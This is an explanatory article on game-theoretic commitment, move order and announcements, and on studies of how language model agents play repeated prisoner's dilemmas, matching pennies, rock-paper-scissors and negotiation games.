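# How language model agents handle commitment and move order in strategic games

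## What commitment and move order change in a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own, such as price competition, arms races, auctions and bargaining. The results can depend greatly on which player chooses first, whether a player can commit to a choice in advance, and whether an opponent learns of a choice before making its own.

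These questions now arise for language model agents too. A language model is a program that continues text, and a language model agent is one that takes actions, such as making offers in a negotiation or picking moves in a game. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) lists studies in which language models play games ranging from small payoff tables to the social deduction games Avalon and Werewolf. Judging how well they play requires some idea of good play, which game theory defines fairly precisely for small games.

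### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of moves. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome. With two players the whole game fits in a table, the payoff matrix, where one player picks the row and the other picks the column. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, give the prisoner's dilemma these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

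| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the move with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. Here defecting is the best response to both cooperation (3 instead of 2) and defection (1 instead of 0), so in game theory terms it dominates cooperating. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

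Most games have no dominant move. The usual prediction for these games is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and a game can have several.

Some games have an equilibrium only if players choose their moves at random. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. One of them wins 1 from the other if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ. No pair of fixed moves is stable, because the loser would always do better by showing the other face. The equilibrium uses a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among moves at random with fixed probabilities. If both players show heads half the time, each has an expected payoff of 0, and neither can raise it by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least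 one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

### Who knows what

In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose at different times. If one player seals a note reading "heads" in an envelope on Monday and the opponent chooses on Friday without having read the note, the game is still simultaneous. In a sequential game, a later player sees an earlier player's choice before choosing.

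A game tree represents this formally, with each branching point standing for a decision. As Deng and colleagues explain, the tree also has information sets, which group together the points that a player cannot tell apart. Friday's player is at one of two points, after heads or after tails, and both are in the same information set while the envelope is shut. Opening the envelope splits that set in two, which changes the game even though the payoffs and dates stay the same.

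The player whose choice is fixed and seen first is the leader, and the player who responds to it is the follower. In matching pennies, leading is a disadvantage because the follower sees the leader's coin and picks the winning face every time. The leader's payoff falls from an expected 0 to a certain −1.

In Battle of the Sexes, moving first is an advantage. Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1 if they meet at the row player's favourite. These payoffs are swapped at the column player's favourite, and both get nothing if they end up apart. When they choose simultaneously, the game has two equilibria in which they meet and a third in which both mix. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they meet only 4/9 of the time. The row player would meet the column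 player a third of the time at the row player's favourite and two thirds of the time at the other event. Both choices give an average payoff of 2/3, so the row player has no reason to change. If the row player moves first, they choose their favourite, and the column player's best response is to join them. The leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1, which is more than either averages in the mixed equilibrium, but the follower would get 2 by leading.

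In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player gains nothing by making an unconditional first move. The other player defects either way, so the leader gets 0 by cooperating and 1, as before, by defecting. A binding promise to match the other player does help. Suppose the row player commits to cooperate if the column player cooperates and to defect otherwise. The column player then gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates, and both get 2. The row player fixes its *rule* first but moves last. The promise has to be binding because, once the column player has cooperated, the row player would get 3 by breaking it.

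Changing one payoff in the prisoner's dilemma can make an unconditional commitment valuable. Turocy and von Stengel describe a service provider that chooses high or low quality while a customer decides whether to buy. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, except that a customer who turns down high quality gets 1 instead of 3. Low quality still dominates for the provider, so the customer doesn't buy and both get 1. If the provider could commit to high quality, the customer's best response would be to buy, and both would get 2. The provider has the same incentive to choose low quality as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the customer's best response to high quality is different. Committing first helps the leader when the follower's best response to the committed move is one the leader wants.

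### Committing to a mixed strategy

A player may also be able to commit to a set of probabilities. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a game that shows why this can be worth more than committing to a single move. (Leader-follower games carry the name of Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that sets its output before its rival.)

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
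| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In the simultaneous game, U dominates D for the row player. The column player foresees U and plays L, so the row player gets 1. If the row player can commit to D, the column player does better with R, and the row player gets 2.

If the row player commits to playing D with probability *q* and U otherwise, the column player expects 1 − *q* from L and *q* from R, so R is a best response when *q* is at least one half. Given R, the row player expects 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q*, so it wants the smallest *q* that still leads the column player to choose R. It gets 2.49 at *q* = 0.51, and 2.5 at *q* = 0.5 if the column player, who is then indifferent, breaks the tie in the row player's favour.

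The follower must know the probabilities but must not see the draw. If the row player tosses a coin to choose between U and D and then reveals which move it is committed to, the column player answers U with L and D with R. The row player then averages 1.5, less than it would get by simply committing to D. In security applications, where a defender randomises its patrols, the follower is usually taken to learn the probabilities through repetition. Conitzer (2016) notes in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that the attacker can watch day after day and learn the distribution before acting. An opponent that meets the leader only once has no such record and needs some other proof of the probabilities.

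*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives the general result for two-player games in which the leader can commit to any mixed strategy and the follower always plays a best response. Taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. The comparison is between sets because ties can leave a range of possible payoffs. The leader's payoffs compare the same way with those from correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal advises each player what to do. Intuitively, the leader can always commit to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower then has no better reply than its own equilibrium strategy.

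A leader who can commit only to a single move, not to a random mix of moves, can do worse than if both players moved at once, as in matching pennies. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, committing to the best mix neither helps nor hurts the leader. Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more players.

When the leader's best commitment is a mix, it almost always relies on the follower breaking a tie in the leader's favor. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is unique and is either a single move or an unstable mix. A mix is unstable if the follower has another reply that is just as good for itself but gives the leader a lower payoff. The even mix in Conitzer's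 game is unstable because the follower can break the tie by playing L, which gives the leader 0.5 instead of 2.5.

Moving to *q* = 0.51 removes the tie and lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.01, and almost all games allow some similar small adjustment. The adjustment gives little protection against a careless follower, because at 0.51 a follower who plays L loses only 0.02, while the leader loses 2. Against a commitment to plain D, the follower loses a full point by making the same mistake. If the follower never errs against plain D, the mix is the better commitment only when the follower errs against it less than about a quarter of the time. A leader that doubts the follower will calculate correctly might reasonably commit to D and accept a payoff of 2.

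### Why removing options can help

All of this assumes that the leader is bound. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how a player can become bound, and his central claim was that it can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of its own freedom. In his main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" would not convince the seller, who knows that the buyer would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if it pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to it. The bet makes the buyer's own position strictly worse, but the seller can now only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

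The device works only if the seller can see the commitment and the buyer cannot undo it. Schelling noted that it can fail in other ways too. The seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Both sides might also commit at once. If each posts a binding letter before the other's arrives, their demands are incompatible and there is no deal. A player known to be unreachable therefore has an advantage, since no message from the opponent can deter it. Schelling also pointed to bargaining through an agent whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. A software agent under fixed instructions could fit that description, but only if the opponent can verify the instructions.

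Threats need the same support. *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) illustrates this with two countries that dispute a territory, a version of the game called Chicken. With illustrative payoffs, each country gets 0 if both mobilise and 2 if neither does. If only one mobilises, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Country 1 would like to deter Country 2 by threatening to mobilise in return. But once Country 2 has mobilised, Country 1 gets 0 if it carries out the threat and 1 if it backs down. Country 2 can work this out and will ignore the threat.

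If Country 1 can commit beforehand to mobilise if and only if Country 2 does, then Country 2 gets 0 from mobilising and 2 from staying at peace, so neither mobilises. With these payoffs, even a one-in-three chance of retaliation is enough, because Country 2 then expects no more than 2 from mobilising. When Country 1 cannot be sure that Country 2 can be deterred at all, the best commitment is often to retaliate with a probability below one, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance.

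A threat or promise is credible if the player would have reason to carry it out when the time came. Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that are not credible, because a player never has to carry out a threat that nobody provokes. Reinhard Selten's refinement, subgame perfection, rules out these equilibria by requiring equilibrium play in every part of the game that could be reached. Backward induction finds subgame-perfect equilibria by solving the last decision first, taking its outcome as given, and working towards the start. A binding commitment changes the result because it removes a later decision or changes its payoffs.

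### When the follower sees badly

A commitment must also be seen, and the theory is surprisingly touchy on this point. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the first-mover advantage. The payoffs of his example, as Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives them, are these:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
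|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower wants to match the leader's action. When both move simultaneously, C is the leader's dominant action, so both play C and each gets 4. When the leader moves first and the follower observes the move perfectly, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

If the follower instead sees the leader's move correctly only 99 times in 100, certain play of S by the leader cannot be an equilibrium. A follower that expected S would attribute an observed C to a faulty signal and play S anyway, so the leader could switch to C and collect 6. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one from the simultaneous game, where the leader plays C and the follower ignores what it sees. This result requires the follower to have a single best response to each of the leader's moves, as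 Huck and Müller (1998) point out in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*.

A leader may not need to worry much about this. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that the conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 0.99. The follower plays S whenever it sees S, and about 49% of the time when it sees C. Because the leader sometimes plays C, seeing C gives the follower information and a reason to react. The leader earns about 4.99, almost the whole value of commitment. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate. The theory thus allows both outcomes, and when Huck and Müller had students play a similar game, play settled near the commitment outcome.

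*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that commitment can also lose its value when the follower must pay to observe the leader. In many standard games, even a small cost makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. A follower that is sure of the leader's move has no reason to pay to see it, and a leader that is not observed has no reason to keep to a move it would otherwise avoid. Commitment regains its value if players are only roughly rational, meaning that they choose better moves more often but not always. We can't assume that a language model reasons perfectly, so neither fragility result firmly predicts how one will behave.

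### Announcements

A binding commitment is a choice, or a rule for choosing, that the player can no longer change and that others can observe. An announcement, which game theorists call cheap talk, is a statement of an intended move that doesn't itself affect payoffs and leaves the player free to do something else. Conitzer notes that in the game with rows U and D, merely announcing D achieves nothing. The row player would gain 1 by playing U instead, whatever the column player did, so the column player should expect U and play L.

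An announcement can be credible when the speaker has a reason to follow it. In Battle of the Sexes, a player who announces its favourite event and is believed wants to go there. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who announces cooperation still gains by defecting. A final move that differs from the announced one is a deviation, and it is premeditated if the player's private plan already contained it before the announcement. Theory predicts that a player who announces cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma will deviate, so doing so may count against a model's honesty but is not evidence that the model misunderstood the game. Schelling argued that when the same players expect to meet again, the value of future agreements can outweigh the gain from cheating now. An announcement is then more credible because the speaker could lose those agreements by breaking it.

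### How a language model is made to play

In these experiments, an ordinary program usually acts as referee. It sends the model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs, the model's role and often a goal, such as earning as many points as possible. The model replies with text, and the referee extracts a move from it. Each such request is a call. The model retains nothing from earlier calls unless the referee includes it in the prompt, so the prompt determines what each player knows about the game.

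To run a simultaneous game, the referee calls one model, stores its move, and calls the other with a prompt that leaves the move out. The calls may be seconds apart, but the game is still simultaneous because neither model knows the other's move when it chooses. Adding the stored move to the second prompt makes the game sequential. In a repeated game, the referee includes a history of past moves and payoffs. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can adjust to an opponent only by using that history.

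The difference between an announcement and a binding commitment also depends on what the referee does. For an announcement, the referee passes the model's message to the opponent and later asks the model for its actual move. For a binding commitment, the referee shows the opponent the chosen move or rule and then carries it out without asking the model again. A prompt that describes a statement as binding but leaves the model free to choose does not test binding commitment.

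Many experiments also divide a model's output into public text, which the referee forwards, and private text, such as a plan or written reasoning, which the referee withholds. Researchers can use private text to tell a premeditated deviation from a change of mind, although a written plan does not prove what produced the move. Private text also makes a leak possible, meaning any path by which an opponent learns an agent's intended move or private limits before it should. In matching pennies, an agent whose public message reveals its planned coin face again gets a payoff of −1.

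A researcher can test a model's mixed strategy by asking for one move in many separate calls and counting the results, or by asking for probabilities and letting the referee make the draw. These methods test different abilities, since a model may state the right odds and still favour one side of the coin when it has to choose. An opponent can exploit that bias, which means using a regularity in a player's behaviour to gain at that player's expense. If a player shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent that wins on a match can play heads every time and gain 0.2 a round on average.

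A model may also move poorly because it misread the rules. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, to turn prose descriptions of games into formal game trees. Simple prompting with worked examples worked poorly, especially when a player lacked information about earlier moves. The researchers then had the models identify the information sets before building the tree, and correct their code from error messages. The best model got all 18 of the team's own test games right this way. To separate misreading from bad strategy, an experimenter can ask the model, before it moves, what each player will know.

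## Repeated matrix games without communication

When two players meet repeatedly, a player can get some of the benefit of a binding commitment without being bound. If it has punished every defection so far, its opponent has reason to expect punishment for the next one. The opponent then faces much the same choice as if the player had signed a contract to match its moves.

### How punishment replaces a contract

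Two strategies come up throughout this literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the game.

Whether these rules deter defection depends on how likely the players are to meet again. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma continues after each round with probability *δ*. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Against grim trigger, a player that always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − *δ*). A player that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when *δ* is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat deters less, because an opponent can defect, cooperate through one round of punishment, and defect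 again. That cycle yields alternating scores of 5 and 0, and cooperation matches it only when *δ* is at least 2/3.

If both players use grim trigger, the threat is credible, because after a defection each expects the other to defect forever, and the best response to that is to defect too. The threat stops working if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect there. A defection in the second-to-last round therefore goes unpunished as well, and by backward induction both players should defect in every round.

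A reputation is weaker than a binding commitment, since the player can abandon it at any time and the opponent has to infer it from past moves. It is also separate from move order, and in the experiments below the players move simultaneously in every round. These experiments can test whether a model builds, recognises or exploits a reputation, but not whether it would gain by moving first or how it would respond after seeing its opponent's move in the same round.

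### GPT-4 as a grim trigger player

Much of the later work builds on *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 1,224 games of ten rounds each. Every game had two players, who each chose between two moves, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination.

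In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 0. The researchers also wrote three simple opponents: one always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. After the third opponent defected, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. In the 2025 journal version, Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 80, 45 and 90 points against the three opponents, exactly what grim trigger would score.

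GPT-4 scored 90 because it kept defecting after its opponent defected once. If it had retaliated once and returned to cooperation in round 3, it would have scored 74. But a player maximizing only its points would also have exploited the opponent that always cooperated, and GPT-4 did so only when told in advance how its opponent would play. When told that its opponent would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. GPT-4 played as if it had a reputation to protect, and it did not change its play in the last round, when a reputation was no longer useful, or when the researchers varied the chance of another round.

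In Battle of the Sexes, meeting at one player's favourite event gave that player 10 points and the other 7. GPT-4's partner was a program that alternated between the two events, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it met its partner in half the rounds and earned 50 points. Alternating in step with the program would have earned 85. Insisting on one event can be good play against a partner that adapts, since a player known never to yield may get its favourite every round, but this program alternated regardless of what GPT-4 chose.

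When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it was given the same history in the role of an outside observer. Asking for a prediction before each choice led GPT-4 to alternate from round 5. The researchers then had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, with or without this predict-first prompt. In Battle of the Sexes, the prompt raised coordination and the participants' scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly raised joint cooperation but had no significant effect on the participants' scores.

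### Do models respond to the chance of meeting again?

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance that a game would end after each round. They ran seven tournaments using the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs and collected nearly 32,000 moves from language models, each with a written rationale. Most tournaments began with ten scripted strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model, with two copies of each. After each of five phases, strategies that scored above average could gain copies, and those that scored below average could lose them.

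When a game has a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, both tit-for-tat and grim trigger make cooperation worthwhile, but at 75% neither does. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves at 10%, 77% at 25% and only 2.2% at 75%. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 95.7% of its moves under the same three conditions. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 players. Each condition was run only once, so chance may have affected the population figures, but the gap in cooperation is too large to be explained by chance. Claude 3 Haiku played in only one tournament, at 10%, and was the most likely to resume cooperating after either side had defected.

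In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) studied the rules behind such play by asking each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4's matched Forgiver, a strategy that defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected.

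Forgiver punishes too lightly to deter defection. With the same 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, a player that always defects against it collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3 per round, the same as cooperating, but the 5 comes first. If the game has an even chance of ending after each round, always defecting earns an average of 7.33 in total, compared with 6 for cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4 nevertheless gave the same answers whether the chance of ending was 1% or 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as that chance rose, as theory suggests they should. Forgiver still came first in 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies, where none of the other strategies was designed to exploit it.

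A known last round is a harder test, because cooperating there gives up points and can't earn any goodwill. In ten-round games between their five models, Pal and colleagues found that only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and that every model cooperated in all the rounds before it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found more variety:

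| Model | Cooperation over ten-round games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly 100% in round 1, 57% in round 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9, 0% in round 10 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% in every round |

Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's pattern to an equilibrium described by the economist David Kreps and colleagues. If a player thinks its opponent might be committed to tit-for-tat, it can do better by cooperating until near the end, even when both players know which round is the last. Claude's cooperation in round 10 might mean that it treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but Affonso grants that Claude may not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

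Repetition seems to affect recent models in general. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that the recent models they tested consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas.

### How far one model's play predicts another's

Overall cooperation rates in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed greatly between versions. Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Cooperation by one version of a model is therefore weak evidence that the next version will cooperate.

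Changing the prompt can affect play as much as changing the model version. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. Llama 3.3 played grim trigger, which cooperates as long as the other player does. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that the language of the prompt sometimes had as strong an effect as the choice of model.

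*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Instructions to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families, so a developer can't assume that the word will make an agent tougher or more cooperative. The families also differed markedly in how readily they forgave and exploited others in repeated games.

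*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also examines why models sometimes appear to cooperate more with copies of themselves. It finds that cooperation depended on policy correlation, meaning that the other player is likely to choose as the model does. Models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy. If two players are certain to choose alike, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so cooperation looks better even without a threat of punishment. Decision theorists dispute this reasoning, since one player's choice doesn't cause the other's and defecting still dominates. The study also finds that models differ drastically in how they respond to signals of similarity.

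Cuhel and colleagues could forecast a model's behaviour in new scenarios after observing it in only five to ten others. Their forecasts explained about half of the variation on average (an *R*² of 0.51) and up to 70%. An opponent that can query the same model could make such forecasts too.

### Beliefs that don't reach the move

GPT-4 predicted that its partner would alternate but did not act on this prediction. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for the source of such failures inside three models with public weights: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their repeated matrix games, the opponent chose between two moves with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer from the history.

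The researchers compared the model's estimate of those probabilities when asked directly with the estimate from a linear probe. The probe is a simple formula fitted to predict the opponent's strategy from the numbers the model computes internally just before it chooses. The researchers call the probe's estimate the model's "internal belief", a technical term that doesn't imply the model believes things as people do.

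They found two gaps. The first, the observation-belief gap, is the difference between the facts of the game and the model's estimates of them. The model's internal beliefs were more accurate than its reports in four of five tasks, which included a poker game and a word game, so a model may have better information about its opponent than it can state. But the internal beliefs became less accurate when the model had to combine several steps of inference, and after many rounds they changed too little in response to new evidence.

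The second is the belief-action gap. In about 95% of the matrix games, a best response to the model's own internal belief would have earned a higher payoff than the model's actual play. For Llama, best responding to its belief would have achieved 96% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the opponent's true strategy, so poor information about the opponent explains little of the loss. Part of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, and a much lower one when it was labeled B.

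Writing the internal belief into the prompt reduced the letter bias and changed the models' moves considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs. The predict-first prompt that helped GPT-4 alternate may therefore not help in other games. Newer models do better in the simplest games. GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its expected payoff by best responding to its own stated belief in only 8.5% of games where players had two moves to choose from, but in 28.1% of games where they had three.

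The researchers also tested how easily a probe could recover each of the opponent's past moves from Llama's internal state in round 15. The first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover, and those in the middle were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at first to make a good impression, defecting in the middle rounds, and cooperating again near the end. With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, an opponent that defected three times against a steady cooperator would earn 6 more points than if it had cooperated, and the cooperator would earn 9 fewer.

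They did not test this attack. A move that a probe recovers less easily may still affect the model's choice, and the prompt contained the whole history. The attack would also fail against a player like GPT-4 that answers any defection by defecting forever, if that player noticed the first defection.

### How a belief about the opponent forms

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, in 250 prisoner's dilemma games of thirty rounds. The model did not know how many rounds there would be. Its prompt gave a 70% chance of another round and showed the ten most recent rounds. It played against five fixed programs, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and an unconditional cooperator.

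The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and recorded which opponent type and which move it would name. The model's belief about the opponent's type generally settled before its choice of move. Against the unconditional cooperator, the belief settled at a median of 40% of the way through the reasoning, and the move at 98%.

Once the model had identified an unconditional cooperator, it usually defected. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Defecting is the best response to such an opponent, since it yields 5 a round instead of 3 and the opponent never retaliates. The model could exploit the unconditional cooperator because its moves were predictable and it had no reputation for punishing defection.

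Tit-for-tat does punish defection, but the model correctly identified the strategy by the end of only about half of the rounds it played against it. In 94.6% of the other rounds, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. Reasoning lowered the model's average probability of choosing the best move against tit-for-tat from 0.71 to 0.35.

The mistake tended to sustain itself. After the model defected, tit-for-tat copied it. As mutual defections filled the ten-round history, tit-for-tat looked more and more like an opponent that always defects, and the model could not have told the two apart from that history alone. It could have found out by cooperating once, which would have lost it 1 point in that round. With a 70% chance of another round, returning to cooperation with tit-for-tat earns an average of 7 points, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect.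 Tit-for-tat could not change its rule, so it was as committed as a player can be, but its commitment did it little good against a model that mistook it for an unconditional defector. These results come from one fairly small model, and larger ones may identify opponents better.

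## Experiments that vary who moves first or what the second player sees

In the repeated games above, each player chose without seeing the other's current move. Other experiments change the order of play, but going first means different things in them. In some, a player acts first, and its opponent sees the move before choosing. In others, a player speaks first in a negotiation, but neither player is bound by what it says. In still others, an opponent reads a player's whole strategy before play starts, but doesn't see the particular moves it will produce.

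In matching pennies, a player that acts first loses every time, but one that speaks first is sure to lose only if it says which side of the coin it will play and then plays that side. A player that chooses heads or tails with equal probability can reveal this strategy without lowering its expected payoff.

### Acting first

*Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared win rates in first and second position for twelve models, all since superseded. The games were tower defence, a card battle and turn-based combat. Each model chose its units or skills within a budget, a simulator ran the battle, and the model could revise its plan after seeing the result. Every pair of models played in both orders.

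Most models' win rates differed by less than five percentage points between going first and going second. Gemini 2 Flash's win rate was 13.2 points higher when it went first, while GPT-4o's was 21.7 points lower and Qwen-Max's was 16.7 points lower.

The small differences could easily be noise. The study covered 4,320 rounds, or about 180 per model in each position if the split was even. With that many rounds, a model with a 50% chance of winning in either position would show a gap of five percentage points or more about a third of the time. GPT-4o's gap is much harder to explain by chance. But the rounds came in series of five, and a model could carry its plan from one round to the next, so the true margin of error is wider than the number of rounds implies.

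It is also unclear what going first meant. Yuan and colleagues define the second mover as the one that responds to the opponent's initial move, yet in their procedure both models write their plans independently from identical prompts. They don't show that the second model saw the first one's plan. If it didn't, the game was simultaneous in the sense used here, and "first" refers to the order of events inside the simulator. In the turn-based combat, for example, one side's three characters all strike before the other side's do. Striking first should help any model, but some models did better going first and others going second. The gaps may therefore reflect how each model handled a particular role more than the value of moving first.

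Some benchmarks include both simultaneous and sequential games, but not the same game in both forms. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, tested 13 models on six simultaneous games and two sequential ones. In one of the sequential games, ten pirates divide some gold. The most senior pirate proposes a split, and if fewer than half of the pirates approve, the others throw the proposer overboard and the next in rank proposes. By backward induction, the first proposer can buy four votes for one piece of gold each and keep the rest. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.9 out of 100 on this game and 37.2 on a simultaneous game in which players decide whether to go to a bar that might be crowded. The two games differ in so many other ways that we can't infer anything about move order from the gap.

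Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, describe their games as simultaneous and sequential, using "sequential" to mean repeated. GPT-4o mini played rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma against itself, either once or over many rounds with a record of the earlier rounds. Within each round, neither player saw the other's move.

Their results bear on move order in another way, because a predictable player loses much of what it would lose by going first. The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time. In one-shot games, GPT-4o mini chose rock 77% of the time on average across seven prompts. It chose rock 90% of the time when the prompt told it to choose randomly, and 87% when the prompt added that randomising was the optimal strategy. An opponent that knew about this bias could win 77% of games on average by always playing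 paper. If it moved second and saw each move, it would win every game. If it couldn't see the moves and the other player randomised properly, it would win only a third.

When the model could see the record of earlier rounds, its play was more even over 100 rounds (40% rock, 43% paper and 17% scissors on average), but still far from a third each. In a 1,000-round game with a differently worded prompt, the share of ties rose from 72% in the first 100 rounds to 81% afterwards. Vidler and Walsh suggest that the players had learned to avoid losing, but a simpler explanation is that both had the same bias. In those later rounds the model chose rock 89% of the time and paper 11%, and two players doing that independently would tie about 80% of the time.

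In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies cooperated in 93% of one-shot games and in all 100 rounds of the repeated game. Vidler and Walsh then added a sentence saying that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation fell to 76% in one-shot games, and both players defected in 99 of the 100 rounds of the repeated game. That sentence changed play more than position did for most models in the battle games, so an experiment on move order has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

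### Opening a negotiation

The first offer in a negotiation is partly talk, because it binds nobody until the other side accepts it, and partly action, because acceptance can end the game. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, an early paper now mainly of historical interest. They built a platform called NegotiationArena and ran 60 negotiations for each ordered pair among GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1.

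In one resource exchange game, one player started with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other started with 5 of X and 25 of Y. The player who ended up with more units in total won. The second player usually won. Excluding ties, GPT-4 won 76% of games against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 went second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it went second.

The payoffs don't explain this advantage. Each player's goal was to maximise its total, and trading creates no new units, so one player's gain was always the other's loss. A player that played correctly would never agree to give more than it got, so every win required a mistake by the loser. Bianchi and colleagues found GPT-4 offering 10 X for 3 Y to "diversify", which would have cut its total from 30 to 23. The advantage may arise because the opening player had the first chance to make an offer like that.

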